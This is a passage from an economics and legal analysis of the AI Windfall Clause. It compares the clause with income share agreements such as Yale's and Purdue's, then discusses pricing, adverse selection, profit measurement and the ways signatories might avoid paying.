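A simpler case shows how much the cost of a claim depends on the odds of a windfall. Suppose a developer would owe the $488.12 billion from O'Keefe and colleagues' 2060 example as a single payment in 15 years. Discounting at 10% a year reduces that sum to about $117 billion, and multiplying by the probability of the windfall gives the cost today.

| Chance of the windfall | Discount rate of 5% | Discount rate of 10% | Discount rate of 20% |
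|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 10% | $23.5 billion | $11.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 50% | $117 billion | $58 billion | $16 billion |

If the developer had to pay the same amount every year from then on, the figures in the 10% column would be eleven times as large.

The promise therefore costs $1.2 billion for a developer that gives itself a 1% chance of a windfall, and $58 billion for one that gives itself a 50% chance. It is cheap only while most people, including the company's own directors, doubt that the windfall will come. That is awkward for a company that raises money by telling investors how much it may earn. If its directors believe what they tell investors, they can't also say the promise is nearly free, which is the argument O'Keefe and colleagues use to defend it under American company law.

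O'Keefe and colleagues have a partial answer. A company that earned a windfall while many people were out of work might face very heavy taxes, or even lose its assets to the state. If signing made that less likely, the clause would replace a cost the company would have borne anyway, and the true price would be lower than the table shows, perhaps much lower. But the illustrative formula gives no credit for taxes, and the contract would not stop a government from taxing a signatory as heavily as any other company. A cautious board would therefore allow for the chance of paying both the tax and the windfall share.

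They also compare the clause with share options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy 120 million shares at six cents each. When he used them in 2012 and 2013, he gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. The grant was reasonable for a company that investors had valued at about $100 million earlier in 2005, even though it looks very generous in hindsight. The comparison supports the legal point that a court should judge a promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. However, Facebook had a share price to work from, and the directors of an AI developer would have no similar figure for a windfall.

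### What nobody can estimate

The largest gap in pricing a windfall claim is the probability that the windfall happens. Purdue could look up the salaries of thousands of past graduates, and a forecast based on them still seems to have been wrong about how many students would pay less than on a loan. Windfalls have no past cases, and the 1% chance in O'Keefe and colleagues' example is an assumption, which they call optimistic. Any developer could defend 0.1% or 10% today, and the expected cost at 10% is a hundred times the expected cost at 0.1%.

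The right discount rate depends on who is valuing the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues chose 10%, roughly the return investors expect from internet software companies. A higher rate seems right for the shareholders, because they would pay only if they had become extremely rich. The public, however, might receive the money just when many people had lost their wages. Like a fire insurance payout, money that comes in hard times is worth more than its average size suggests, which supports using a low rate. If the chance of a windfall is 1%, the promise might cost the shareholders $0.3 billion at a 20% rate and be worth $2.3 billion to the public at a 5% rate. Both sides could therefore gain from such a contract even if they agreed about the odds, which is a strong reason to want one.

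But it only works if money still buys what people need. Advanced AI might make most goods so cheap that $488 billion would buy much more than it does now. It might also raise the price of whatever stayed scarce, such as land or energy, and leave people who live on payouts no better off. Economists have no comparable period to estimate either effect from.

Growth would also change the payment. The forecast behind the 2060 example, a GWP of $268 trillion, may not allow for advanced AI. If AI doubled GWP to $536 trillion, a profit of $5 trillion would fall just short of 1% of GWP, and the company would owe $44.6 billion instead of $488.12 billion. Profits would probably grow too, but the payment would stay the same share of GWP only if they grew as fast as GWP.

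A market price would help, but nobody trades claims on an AI windfall. The closest traded assets are shares in AI companies. Their prices reflect every possible future, including the many in which a company does well but never comes near 1% of GWP, so they don't show the value of the rare outcome that the clause covers. An option that paid out only at an enormous share price would be a closer match, but exchange-traded options rarely last more than about three years.

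A distributor could get a market price for its claim by selling a small part of it. In the example with a 1% chance and a 10% discount rate, one hundredth of the claim should sell for about $12 million. If the best offer were $1 million, buyers would either think a windfall was much less likely than 1% or expect the developer not to pay, and the price alone wouldn't show which.

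## Who agrees to share future income

A percentage of income that is fair for the average student is a bad deal for one who expects to earn much more. Students with good prospects therefore have a reason to borrow instead. This problem, which economists call adverse selection, leaves the investor with students who earn less than the investor assumed when setting the percentage.

### How a market can disappear

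Suppose four students each want $10,000, and an investor who cannot tell them apart offers it to each for 3% of her income. In today's money, their expected payments are $16,000, $12,000, $8,000 and $4,000. The average is $10,000, so the investor breaks even if all four sign. But each student knows her own prospects, and will accept expected payments of up to $13,000 because the agreement protects her against a bad career.

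| Share of income | Expected payments of the students still interested | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $16,000, $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 | The student who would pay $16,000 |
| 3.75% | $15,000, $10,000, $5,000 | The student who would pay $15,000 |
| 5% | $13,333, $6,667 | The student who would pay $13,333 |
| 7.5% | $10,000 | Nobody |

Each time the remaining student with the best prospects leaves, the investor has to raise the percentage to break even, and the higher percentage drives out the next one. Eventually only the student with the worst prospects is left, paying two and a half times the original share. The other three go without protection they would have bought at a price based on their own prospects.

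In a large group, every student may end up refusing an income share agreement. Almost every student has classmates with slightly worse prospects, and she will refuse if making up for their lower payments costs her more than the protection against a low income is worth to her. If this is true at every level of prospects, investors can't break even at any percentage of income, and they stop offering the contract.

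### Yale's Tuition Postponement Option

The economist James Tobin had this danger in mind when he helped Yale design its plan. Yale University's *The Yale Tuition Postponement Seminar* (1972) records how he and the university's officers explained it to other colleges in November 1971. For each $1,000 of tuition that students postponed, they owed 0.4% of their yearly income for up to 35 years. A graduate who had postponed $5,000 and earned $20,000 would pay $400 a year. (Some later accounts give the rate as 4%, which would have taken a fifth of that graduate's income.) Members also had to pay at least $29 a year per $1,000 postponed, so over 35 years even the poorest would repay what they had received, without interest.

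Yale's plan was unusual because students shared their debt. Those who started paying in the same year formed a group, and everyone in it kept paying until the group had cleared its combined debt with interest or 35 years had passed. If a member defaulted, the others covered the loss. Yale expected a group to finish paying in 26 or 27 years.

High earners could leave early by paying 150% of what they had postponed, plus interest. Tobin admitted that nobody had chosen this figure scientifically. Some members had to pay more than their own debt because others would pay less, but without a limit on the extra, students who expected to be rich would never join.

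Suppose ten members each postponed $5,000, so the group owes $50,000. If everyone stayed, two of them would pay $12,000 each in today's money, and the other eight would pay an average of $3,250. If those two leave by paying $7,500 each, the other eight have to pay a total of $35,000 instead of $26,000, or about 35% more. The buyout brings in more than the leavers borrowed, but people use it only when staying would cost them even more.

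Yale students were keen at first. The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971) reported that 1,350 students, nearly a quarter of the university, were receiving a total of $1 million in the first semester. Yale's comptroller, Albert Buesking, told the November seminar that future lawyers and doctors were not avoiding the plan. But shortly before graduation, when students knew far more about their careers than they had at signing, they could leave by repaying the money with ordinary interest. Buesking expected the plan to work unless the students who were going to do well left then.

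The plan closed to new students in 1978. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *The Yale Tuition Postponement Option* attributes this to adverse selection, more generous federal aid, and the difficulty of keeping in touch with graduates and getting them to disclose their incomes. It gives no figures on who joined, so there is little evidence that students signed up because they had poor prospects. There is better evidence that members left because they had done well financially. According to the Yale Daily News, the wealthier members bought themselves out, others defaulted, and the remaining members had to carry more of the debt.

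High interest rates would have made the groups take much longer to pay even without adverse selection. Yale borrowed at short-term rates and passed the cost on to graduates. It had forecast that the groups would finish paying in 26 or 27 years, assuming that the interest rate would exceed the growth of graduates' incomes by three percentage points. In 1980 the prime rate, to which Yale's borrowing costs were tied, passed 20%, and few graduates' incomes can have been growing at the 17% a year needed to match that assumption.

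After complaints and threats of lawsuits, Yale changed the terms in 1999. Members who had paid regularly made their last payments in 2001, several years before most groups were due to finish, and Yale refunded some earlier payments because of a change in tax law. Group liability gave the university some protection from defaults, but it also made reliable members pay for people they had not chosen and could not supervise. If AI developers set up a joint fund with the same rule, each would have a reason to leave as soon as another stopped paying.

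### What students know that investors don't

The Yale story cannot show how much students knew about their prospects when they signed. Herbst and Hendren estimated what students know from a national survey that asked people who entered college in 2011–12 what they expected to happen after college, and later recorded what did happen. They predicted each student's outcome from facts a financier could also see, such as the college and the subject, and then added the student's own forecast. If the forecast improves the prediction, the student knew something the financier did not.

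The forecasts did improve predictions of earnings, employment, staying in college and repaying loans. Herbst and Hendren then calculated what an investor would have to charge if students with worse prospects took the same income-share contract. A typical student would have to expect to repay $1.64 in present value for every $1 of financing. On $10,000 that is $16,400, and the extra $6,400 covers the investor's losses on the students with worse prospects. They estimate that students do not value the protection that highly, so the private market unravels as in the example with four students.

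Eligible applicants nevertheless accepted 442 of the 860 income share agreements Purdue offered them. For the first two years, students could learn the terms only by applying, which let Mumford compare those who accepted with those who refused. The two groups had similar test scores and parental incomes. Those who accepted had slightly better grades, but were no more cautious about risk or averse to debt. Students' choices did seem to vary with how involved their parents were in their finances.

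Students did respond to the price. Among majors where students owed the same percentage of their income, a major whose graduates started on $10,000 more had a participation rate about six percentage points lower. Purdue could have reduced this effect by dividing the majors into smaller groups, each with its own percentage.

The absence of selection on grades is surprising because good students, many of whom signed, had a reason to refuse Purdue's offer. Pollack reports that students who have paid more than they would have on a Parent PLUS loan had average grades of 3.15 to 3.18 on the four-point scale, compared with 3.02 to 3.04 for those who have paid less.

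The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An investor can ask for test scores and grades, while Herbst and Hendren measured what students know beyond such facts. Mumford also found some sign of this private knowledge. In a survey that about 60% of applicants answered, those who had accepted an ISA expected to start on about $3,000 less than those who had refused. Their actual starting salaries were $3,000 to $5,000 lower than those of similar students. Mumford's preferred explanation is moral hazard, meaning that they took lower-paid jobs because part of the salary would go to someone else. But they may already have been planning to take such jobs when they signed. The survey cannot settle this, because students answered it after accepting or refusing the ISA, and only about 180 graduates reported a salary.

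The studies differ on how much damage this knowledge causes. If a student earns $57,000 instead of $60,000, the investor receives 5% less, which a slightly higher percentage of income could make up. That is a much smaller adjustment than $1.64 on the dollar. But Purdue's applicants were unusual because they had already used up their federal loans, and the data exclude students who never considered an ISA. Purdue's investors also accepted a low return. The programme shows that a university can run ISAs for a few hundred students without losing the best of them, but not that a profit-seeking investor could do the same for students in general. Herbst and Hendren's estimate is the better guide to that.

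### Which developers would sign

AI developers have private knowledge too, and O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a firm should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises.

Suppose the goodwill from signing is worth $2 billion to any developer. In the earlier example with a single payment in 15 years and a 10% discount rate, each percentage point of windfall probability adds about $1.2 billion to the expected cost of signing. A developer would then sign only if it put its own chance of a windfall below about 1.7%. Ten such signatories would have at most a 17% chance between them. The remaining probability, at least 83%, would cover windfalls earned by firms that had refused and futures in which nobody earns one.

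If a promising developer refuses, the remaining signatories owe exactly what they owed before, so nothing drives them out, whereas an ISA investor turned down by a promising student loses money on the others and has to raise the price. The clause could therefore keep many signatories for years and still be unlikely to bring in any money.

Private knowledge doesn't stop companies from selling shares, however. Tobin pointed out, in discussing Yale's plan, that the stock market values each business separately, while a university has to offer all its students the same terms. Investors in an AI developer can demand information and bargain over the price. A windfall claim could draw on the same information if each developer negotiated its own terms, but the public hasn't invested money and so has much less power to demand it.

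### When signing could make a race safer

A developer might still sign if the clause made its rivals behave better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this with a model of firms racing to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the largest historical upheavals did.

Each firm in the model has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could go without precautions. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e. Enmity, e, is high when a firm thinks a rival's victory is nearly as bad as a disaster.

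Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up, and let e be the level of enmity. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it will stay behind as long as s is no higher than Δ ÷ e. The leader chooses that level, or full safety if its advantage is at least as large as e. With an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster.

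Under a clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms value the donation less than their own profits but may prefer it to a rival's profits. Their dislike of the donation, d, ranges from 0 (as good as their own profits) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause makes losing less bad relative to winning, which has the same effect as multiplying e by (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd).

If firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 40% to 72%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 even though it gives away half its prize, because it is much more likely to survive and keep the rest.

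Bova and colleagues find that such gains are common. In their main example, two firms would both do better by pledging the entire prize if d was at most about 0.4. By their formulas, that pledge would cut the average risk of disaster from about 23% to zero. The case for signing is stronger when there are more competitors or the race is closer, because there is more danger to remove. They also find that firms that signed before learning one another's strengths would seldom want to drop the clause afterward.

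A leader far ahead of the others is the exception. If its advantage in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.2, it would choose full safety without any clause, and signing would cut its payoff from 1 to 0.9. So even in a model favourable to the clause, the firm most certain to win has no reason to sign.

The model does not include adverse selection in the strict sense. Firms decide either when nobody knows any firm's capability or when everybody knows every firm's. Bova and colleagues leave out the case in which each firm knows only its own capability, because a pledge would then also reveal something about how capable the firm is. Yale's and Purdue's students were in that situation, and AI developers probably are today.

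Several other assumptions favour the clause. The model assumes that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that a disaster hurts all firms equally. A developer that expects to profit from fairly safe products would gain much less from its rivals' caution. The model also assumes that the winner pays, which Bova and colleagues call the largest concern about credibility. Their finding that firms would stick to an early clause covers only the period before the race ends, and after a safe victory the winner no longer needs the clause to restrain anyone.

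### Who controls the money

A badly designed clause could make a race more dangerous. If a chief executive owns 2% of a company that earns $2.4 trillion in a year, that stake's share of the profits is $48 billion. Under the illustrative formula, the company would owe $250.8 billion. If the chief executive could decide where that money went, winning would bring control of more than five times as much money as the stake earns. The clause would take money from outside shareholders and let the person who decides how fast the company moves choose how to spend it.

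The model supports this objection. Its safety gains depend on winners and losers valuing the donation equally. If the winner treats the donation as its own money, and the losers think it no better than the winner's profits, the payoffs and the risk of disaster are the same as they would be without the clause. Executives who would rather direct a vast fund than pay dividends would have even more reason to neglect safety.

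O'Keefe and colleagues have a good reply, because their design sends the money to a separate distributor. If an independent trust received it, the chief executive's stake would earn about $43 billion instead of $48 billion and bring no power over the rest, so the reward for winning would shrink slightly. But the company would probably help write the trust's rules and choose its first trustees. Leaving those choices until later would invite the problem the trust is meant to solve, so the clause should name the trustees, or a body outside the company that appoints them, on the day of signing.

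Another solution would let each shareholder direct a part of the donation in proportion to their shares. This would remove the chief executive's extra power, but shareholders who already gave to charity could reduce their other gifts, so the public might gain very little.

### Signing early, together or by law

Tobin thought income-based finance suited undergraduates better than medical or law students, because undergraduates knew less about what they would earn. The same reasoning favours asking developers to sign before anyone knows which of them will earn a windfall. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2020, because the leading developers can compare their latest systems with those of their rivals. A company that signs early also has more time to come to regret the agreement.

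Signing together would address a different worry, that a firm signing alone would be at a disadvantage. In Bova and colleagues' model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no firm risks being the only one to pay. However, this gives each firm a veto, and the firm with the largest lead is the most likely to use it. Requiring only four of the five largest developers to sign, for example, would remove the veto but leave the leader free to stay out.

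Joint action is hard to arrange even among friendly institutions that are not competing for a trillion-dollar prize. Before Yale went ahead, the Ford Foundation tried to bring 22 colleges and universities into a shared experiment. According to Yale University, they gave up after about three months because they could not get their plans ready in time, and only Duke also started a scheme that year, on a smaller scale.

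A government could also reward developers for signing. Herbst and Hendren find that subsidies could open the missing market for students and leave them considerably better off, because they let investors charge a percentage that students with good prospects will accept. But the sums are much larger for developers. A contract or tax break worth $2 billion might persuade a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall, but it would not persuade one with a 50% chance, for which the promise costs $58 billion in the earlier example.

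The remaining option is a law that binds every developer. A firm could not then avoid the clause by concealing its prospects, so adverse selection would disappear among the developers the law covers. The obligation would be much closer to a tax than to a promise, and its value would depend on the state's power to collect it from a company that can relocate.

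## How income is measured and how payment is avoided

Anyone with a claim on future income, whether under a contract or a law, needs to find out what the promisor earned. ISA servicers, the companies that collect the payments, have to rely on documents that graduates send them or let them see.

### How servicers check a graduate's income

Back Boiler's *Income Share Agreement (Academic Year)* (2019), the disclosure form for Purdue's programme, describes how the fund measured a graduate's income. The fund calculated her first payments from a payslip or an employer's letter, and recalculated them when she reported a new salary and each June. Once a year it compared her payments with her tax documents and billed her for any shortfall. It also asked her to authorise it to request her tax return from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It needed her signature because the IRS gives tax records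 to third parties only with the taxpayer's consent, according to the agency's *Income Verification Express Service*.

If a graduate didn't send her income records, the fund assumed that her income had risen by 10%. This overcharged graduates whose pay had stayed the same, but it also let those whose pay had doubled pay less than their full share. With a share of 4%, a graduate whose income rose from $50,000 to $100,000 would pay $2,200 a year instead of $4,000 until the fund obtained her records.

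Upstart, an American company, raised money for individuals from investors. Promisors who signed its 2014 *Income Share Agreement* gave the company advance permission, through a limited power of attorney, to request their tax transcripts for the whole term. They estimated their own monthly payments and, after filing a tax return, settled any difference from what they owed. Anyone who had paid less than 70% of the year's total could owe a fee of 5% of the shortfall.

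These checks work best for salaries, which employers also report. De Silva (2024) notes in *Insurance Versus Moral Hazard in Income-Contingent Student Loan Repayment* that studies of random audits find that people misreport less than 1% of wages and similar income from which employers withhold tax, and that most individual tax evasion involves self-employment. A self-employed graduate can also lower her payments without lying, for example by delaying a large invoice until just after the term ends.

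Gains on shares are harder to collect on. A founder who takes a salary of $30,000 while her stake grows to $5 million has a taxable income of about $30,000 until she sells. Upstart's term was normally five years, so she could avoid sharing the gain by selling in the sixth. Hey Coach's *Income Share Agreement*, a template for a training company in Bangalore, deals with this by counting share awards and deferred pay as income when the graduate earns them. It also counts money that an employer pays to a related party for the graduate's work. But someone then has to value untraded shares. The template also counts only income from work in software, data science and similar fields, so a programmer who moves into general management could argue that she owes nothing.

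Moving abroad doesn't end the obligation under either contract. If a promisor stopped filing American tax returns, Upstart could estimate her income "in good faith", though it might have had little information to use. Hey Coach's graduates agree to complete any similar forms for a foreign tax authority, but the forms help only if that authority releases records to private companies.

### What happens when a graduate stops reporting

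If a promisor doesn't report her income, both contracts replace the unknown share of it with a fixed sum. Under Upstart's terms, a promisor who failed to send a tax return was in default if she still hadn't sent it 30 days after a warning. The company could then claim the original funding plus 10% for each year or part of a year since she received it. On $10,000, that comes to $11,000 in the first year and $15,000 in the fifth. A promisor with no income, who would have owed nothing if she had sent the return, could therefore owe more than she had received.

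A very successful promisor who withheld her income records might save money by paying $15,000, because her payments could otherwise have reached Upstart's cap of three times the funding, or $30,000. Upstart kept the right to claim its actual losses instead, but it would have needed those records to prove them.

Hey Coach normally takes 17% of a graduate's income for 24 months, once she earns at least $50,000 a year, up to a cap of $30,000. If she is 90 days late with her documents, it can demand the full $30,000, less anything already paid. A graduate on $60,000 would normally pay $20,400 in total, so refusing to report could cost her another $9,600. A graduate on $90,000 would reach the cap anyway, so the penalty adds nothing to what she owes. Such penalties therefore deter ordinary earners more than high earners. The Windfall Clause has no payment cap, so its drafters would need another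 way to set the sum owed by a company that withheld its accounts. They could copy Purdue and assume a rise on last year's profit, but a rise of 10% would be far too low for a company growing as fast as Nvidia.

### What borrowers do to avoid paying

A promisor can also avoid payment by earning less, even while reporting income honestly. The best evidence of this moral hazard comes from government student loans, where the tax authority collects the payments and borrowers have few ways to hide a salary.

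De Silva studied the tax records of all 4 million Australians who had such a loan between 1991 and 2019. Borrowers whose income passed the threshold had to repay a percentage of their whole income, as under most ISAs. In 2005 the government raised the threshold from about A$26,000 to A$35,000, and the lowest repayment rate from 3% to 4%. At the new threshold, a borrower who earned one more dollar had to repay about A$1,400.

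Before the change, unusually many borrowers reported incomes just below A$26,000. Afterwards that cluster disappeared and a new one formed just below A$35,000. People without student debt showed no such shift, so the loan terms almost certainly caused the shift among borrowers.

Some of the borrowers may have hidden income, but de Silva gives good reasons to think that many worked less. In hospitality, where people can easily change their hours, 80% more borrowers had incomes just below the threshold than just above it. Among information technology professionals, whose hours vary little, the difference was 5%. In the 2016 census, borrowers just below the threshold reported working about one hour a week less than those just above it, or 2.6% of a standard week. The clustering was almost as strong among people who earned only wages, which are hard to misreport.

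The effect on work was modest. In de Silva's model of borrowers' working hours, a temporary 10% rise in take-home pay would increase those hours by only about 1.1%. The model also implies that replacing fixed repayments with a well-designed income-based loan would benefit borrowers as much as a 1.3% rise in lifetime consumption, at no extra cost to the government. In Stanford's *What if student loan payments were tied to your paycheck?* (2025), de Silva said the insurance these loans provide was worth much more than the lost work.

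ISA investors should probably expect more avoidance than this. An Australian who stays below the threshold usually just postpones payment, because the debt remains. In de Silva's model, the clustering would shrink by 60% if borrowers expected to repay in full. If an ISA counts months of low income towards its term, the graduate never has to make up the payments for those months, and so gains more by avoiding them.

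Britton and Gruber (2020), in *Do income contingent student loans reduce labor supply?*, looked for the same clustering among British borrowers at several repayment thresholds between 2002 and 2014. But they found no sign that the loans made people work less, at least among those earning close to a threshold. Their data, described in an earlier version of the study, *Do Income Contingent Student Loan Programs Distort Earnings?* (2019), link people who borrowed between 1998 and 2008 to their official tax records.

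The most likely explanation is the repayment formula. England takes a percentage only of income above the threshold, while Australia took a percentage of all income, as Norton (2024) explains in *Why does the Universities Accord final report suggest repaying HELP debt*. An English borrower who earns one pound over the threshold owes a few pence, and so has little reason to turn down a shift. In *Do very high tax rates induce bunching?*, Chapman and Leigh put the effective Australian tax rate on the dollar that crosses the threshold as high as 76,000%, yet found only a small amount of clustering. However, Britton and Gruber's result is weak evidence about borrowers far above the threshold, who also pay on each extra pound and might work slightly less without forming a visible cluster.

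The Windfall Clause uses the English kind of formula, so its thresholds should cause little clustering if companies respond as British borrowers did. But a company can often report a lower profit without making its owners poorer, whereas a worker usually has to give up pay to lower their income.

### Which profit to share

Profit depends on decisions about which sales and costs belong to a given year, and the company's managers make many of those decisions. Even honest accounts contain several measures of profit, which can differ widely. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million but a net loss of $23.3 billion. *Fortune* reported that most of the net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares.

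Anthropic is too small to owe anything under the Windfall Clause, so the table shows a simple charge of 1% a year on each measure. The $1 trillion market value is an assumption.

| Measure | Amount | Payment for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $170 million |
| Operating profit | −$567 million | Nothing |
| Net profit | −$23.3 billion | Nothing |
| Market value | $1 trillion | $2.5 billion |

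Revenue is the hardest of these measures to understate, because customers keep records of what they paid. But a charge on revenue ignores costs. A company that buys computing for $95 and resells it for $100 would pay as much as one that earns $100 from software that costs almost nothing to run.

Operating profit allows for costs but gives managers more control over the reported figure. A developer that rents an extra $50 billion of computing lowers its profit by $50 billion that year. If it buys $50 billion of chips and spreads their cost evenly over five years, its profit falls by only $10 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a badly designed clause would encourage unnecessary spending on equipment. Even under a well-designed clause, a company could choose between renting and buying depending on when it wanted to report the profit. Much of this spending would be sensible, so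 an outsider would struggle to distinguish a company avoiding the clause from one trying to grow.

The Windfall Clause uses profit before tax, which is usually closer to net profit than to operating profit and so includes charges like the one on Anthropic's notes. Such a charge typically arises when a company's shares rise in value, because the right to exchange debt for shares then becomes more valuable too. The company records a loss even though it has paid out no cash. A signatory could make an operating profit of $20 billion in a quarter, report a loss because investors had become more optimistic about it, and owe nothing.

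Changing to operating profit would remove this problem but create another, since the gain from selling a whole business may fall outside operating profit. Drafters would do better to keep profit before tax and add back changes in the value of the company's own notes and shares. They could also set a minimum payment based on revenue for very large companies, which would limit how much those companies could save through clever accounting. But a signatory might then owe money in a year of real losses, as it could under a charge on market value.

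The distributor needs to be able to check whichever measure the clause uses. O'Keefe and colleagues would use the signatory's financial statements and an estimate of GWP from a body such as the World Bank. Publicly listed companies have to publish audited accounts, but many private companies don't. A clause for a private developer should give the distributor the right to send in its own auditors, as Hey Coach's template does for a graduate earning $50,000.

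### Three escapes

O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways a signatory might avoid a large payment, and admit that others probably remain.

A company could record its profits in a parent, subsidiary or sister company that hasn't signed the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent sign and add up the profits of everything it owns, in every country. This should work well against ordinary tax planning, because moving a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country would leave the group's total unchanged. But if the AI developer DeepMind signed and its parent Alphabet did not, profits that Alphabet recorded in another subsidiary could go uncounted. The total also depends on which companies the parent controls. Group accounts include all the profits of a company that the parent controls, but normally only 40% of the profits of one in which it holds a 40% stake without control.

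O'Keefe and colleagues add that shifting profits could breach the duty to perform a contract in good faith, though that duty is weaker in some countries. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the clause, John Bridge warns that English courts rarely read such a duty into a contract and tend to interpret even a written one narrowly. He recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start and naming the particular manoeuvres it bans. A signatory might also have to give the distributor a day's notice before transferring certain AI rights in exchange for shares, so that the distributor could ask a court to stop the transfer. Several weeks would be safer, because a day is very little time to understand a complicated transaction.

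A signatory might instead pay its profits to shareholders before the distributor could claim its share. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a company may pay dividends only from its surplus, after allowing for its debts, and that a binding windfall payment is a debt. Bridge also argues that dividends aren't a concern, because they don't reduce profit and so don't change the amount owed. A company could still distribute cash all year before anyone calculated the annual payment, but requiring it to set money aside every quarter would deal with that at little expense.

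Bonuses are a greater risk than dividends because they count as a cost and so reduce profit. If a company with profits of $2.4 trillion paid an extra $400 billion in bonuses to its founders and senior staff, its profit would fall to $2 trillion and its windfall payment would fall by $80 billion. Where the founders are also the main shareholders, these bonuses are in effect dividends. A clause could add any pay above a generous limit back to profit, and treat interest on loans from major shareholders the same way.

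Finally, a signatory could sell its AI systems to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply with an example in which the clause takes two-thirds of what the systems earn, so if the systems are worth $3 trillion, the shareholders can expect to keep $1 trillion. Selling at full price gains them nothing, because the proceeds count as profit and the clause takes two-thirds of those too. Selling for less would leave them worse off, and directors who agreed to it would breach their duty to the shareholders.

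The reply is convincing for a system that has already succeeded, but much less so for one that hasn't. Suppose a developer owns an unfinished system with a 2% chance of earning $5 trillion in one year and a 98% chance of earning nothing. Ignoring the delay before any earnings, the system is worth $100 billion to a buyer not bound by the clause. If the developer kept the system and it succeeded, the developer would owe $770.8 billion, assuming GWP of $120 trillion. The expected cost of the clause is 2% of that, or $15.4 billion. If the developer instead sold the system for $100 billion and had no other profits that year, it would owe nothing, because payments start at $120 billion.

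The shareholders would therefore gain $15.4 billion from an early sale at a fair price, and the directors' duty to them would favour selling. Bridge warns that a developer could also put a future windfall out of reach without realising it. The remedy is to let a signatory sell important AI systems only to buyers who accept the clause. This would lower the price by about $15.4 billion in the example and might rule out some buyers, which is a real drawback for a developer that needs to raise money.

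### Splitting the company

Shareholders can also divide the business in two and keep both halves. The signatory moves half of its operations into a new company and gives that company's shares to its existing shareholders. Nobody pays for the shares, so there is no sale price to count as profit. The shareholders then own both companies directly, and separate accounts replace the group accounts.

Because of the brackets, a company can greatly reduce what it owes by splitting up. A company with profits of 2% of GWP owes 0.209% of GWP, but two independent companies with profits of 1% each owe 0.009% each, or 0.018% together. The table shows the result for total profits of $2.4 trillion, assuming that every new company is still subject to the clause.

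| Number of equal companies | Profit of each | Total owed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | $21.6 billion |
| 4 | $600 billion | $19.2 billion |
| 20 | $120 billion | Nothing |

The first split saves $229.2 billion a year, more than 90% of the payment. Before tax, shareholders would gain even if running two companies instead of one wasted 9% of their profits. The split would also be easy to defend in public, since regulators and politicians often want very large technology companies to be smaller. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that there would be less need for the clause if competition authorities broke up a dominant AI company, but this is true only if the new companies compete and prices fall.

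The most direct protection is a successor rule. The contract would add together the profits of the signatory and every company that later separated from it, apply the brackets to the total, and divide the payment in proportion to profits. Each half would then owe $125.4 billion. But each company's payment would depend on a business it no longer controlled. If one half earned an extra $100 billion, the other would owe about $4.6 billion more although its own profits hadn't changed. Each would need to see the other's accounts, and investors would pay less for both. The rule could exempt small businesses and expire after 20 years or so, but a company could then wait for it to expire.

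Drafters could instead treat companies with mostly the same owners as one. This would catch the split on the day it happened, but shares change hands, so the overlap in ownership could fall below any chosen threshold within a few years. A low threshold might also combine businesses that had never been connected, because the same investment funds own large stakes in most big listed companies.

A single rate on all profits would remove the advantage of splitting. It would have to be 10.45% to collect the same $250.8 billion from the undivided company. But few companies would sign on those terms. If Nvidia's profits continued at their recent pace, it would owe $32.4 billion a year instead of $1.9 billion, and smaller developers would start paying as soon as they made any profit.

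Payment in shares offers partial protection against such a split. A non-profit that already held a tenth of the signatory's shares would, like any other shareholder, receive a tenth of the new company's shares. But in O'Keefe and colleagues' version, the non-profit holds only convertible bonds until a windfall, and if the split kept both companies below the trigger, it could never exchange them for shares. The bonds would need a successor rule too, or the developer would have to hand over the shares at the start, when they already have value and giving them away is no longer nearly free.

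The successor rule seems the best of these choices, because it costs a signatory nothing unless the company splits. Drafters would have to include it from the start, since a company that could save $229.2 billion a year by splitting would have little reason to accept it later.

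## When regulators treat an income share agreement as a loan

The drafters of a contract can choose its percentage, trigger and penalties, but not the laws that apply to it. American ISA providers used to tell students that an ISA was not a loan. From 2021, regulators disagreed and applied the rules that protect borrowers to ISAs. Lawyers call such a decision recharacterisation, and it can reduce what a promisor owes or cancel the contract.

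### What depends on the word "loan"

Most of the federal rules come from the Truth in Lending Act. A lender must state the amount financed, the finance charge (the cost of the credit in dollars) and the annual percentage rate (the same cost as a yearly rate), so that borrowers can compare offers. Private education lenders must also warn students that they may still have to repay after bankruptcy, and they cannot charge students for repaying early.

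Another federal rule, the Holder Rule, applies to contracts that are transferred. Suppose a school lets a student pay later, sells her contract to an investor, and turns out to have taught her nothing useful. Without the rule, the investor could demand the money and tell her to take her complaint to the school, which might have closed. The rule requires the school to print a notice in the contract that makes any later owner subject to the student's claims against the school. She can then use the school's failings as a defence against the investor and recover up to the amount she has already paid.

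These rules apply only to credit, which federal law defines as the right to delay paying a debt, to take on a debt and pay it later, or to buy something and pay for it later. An ISA provider can argue that a student has no debt when she signs, because she may never earn enough to owe anything. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices consumer lending, rejected this argument in three cases.

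### Better Future Forward, 2021

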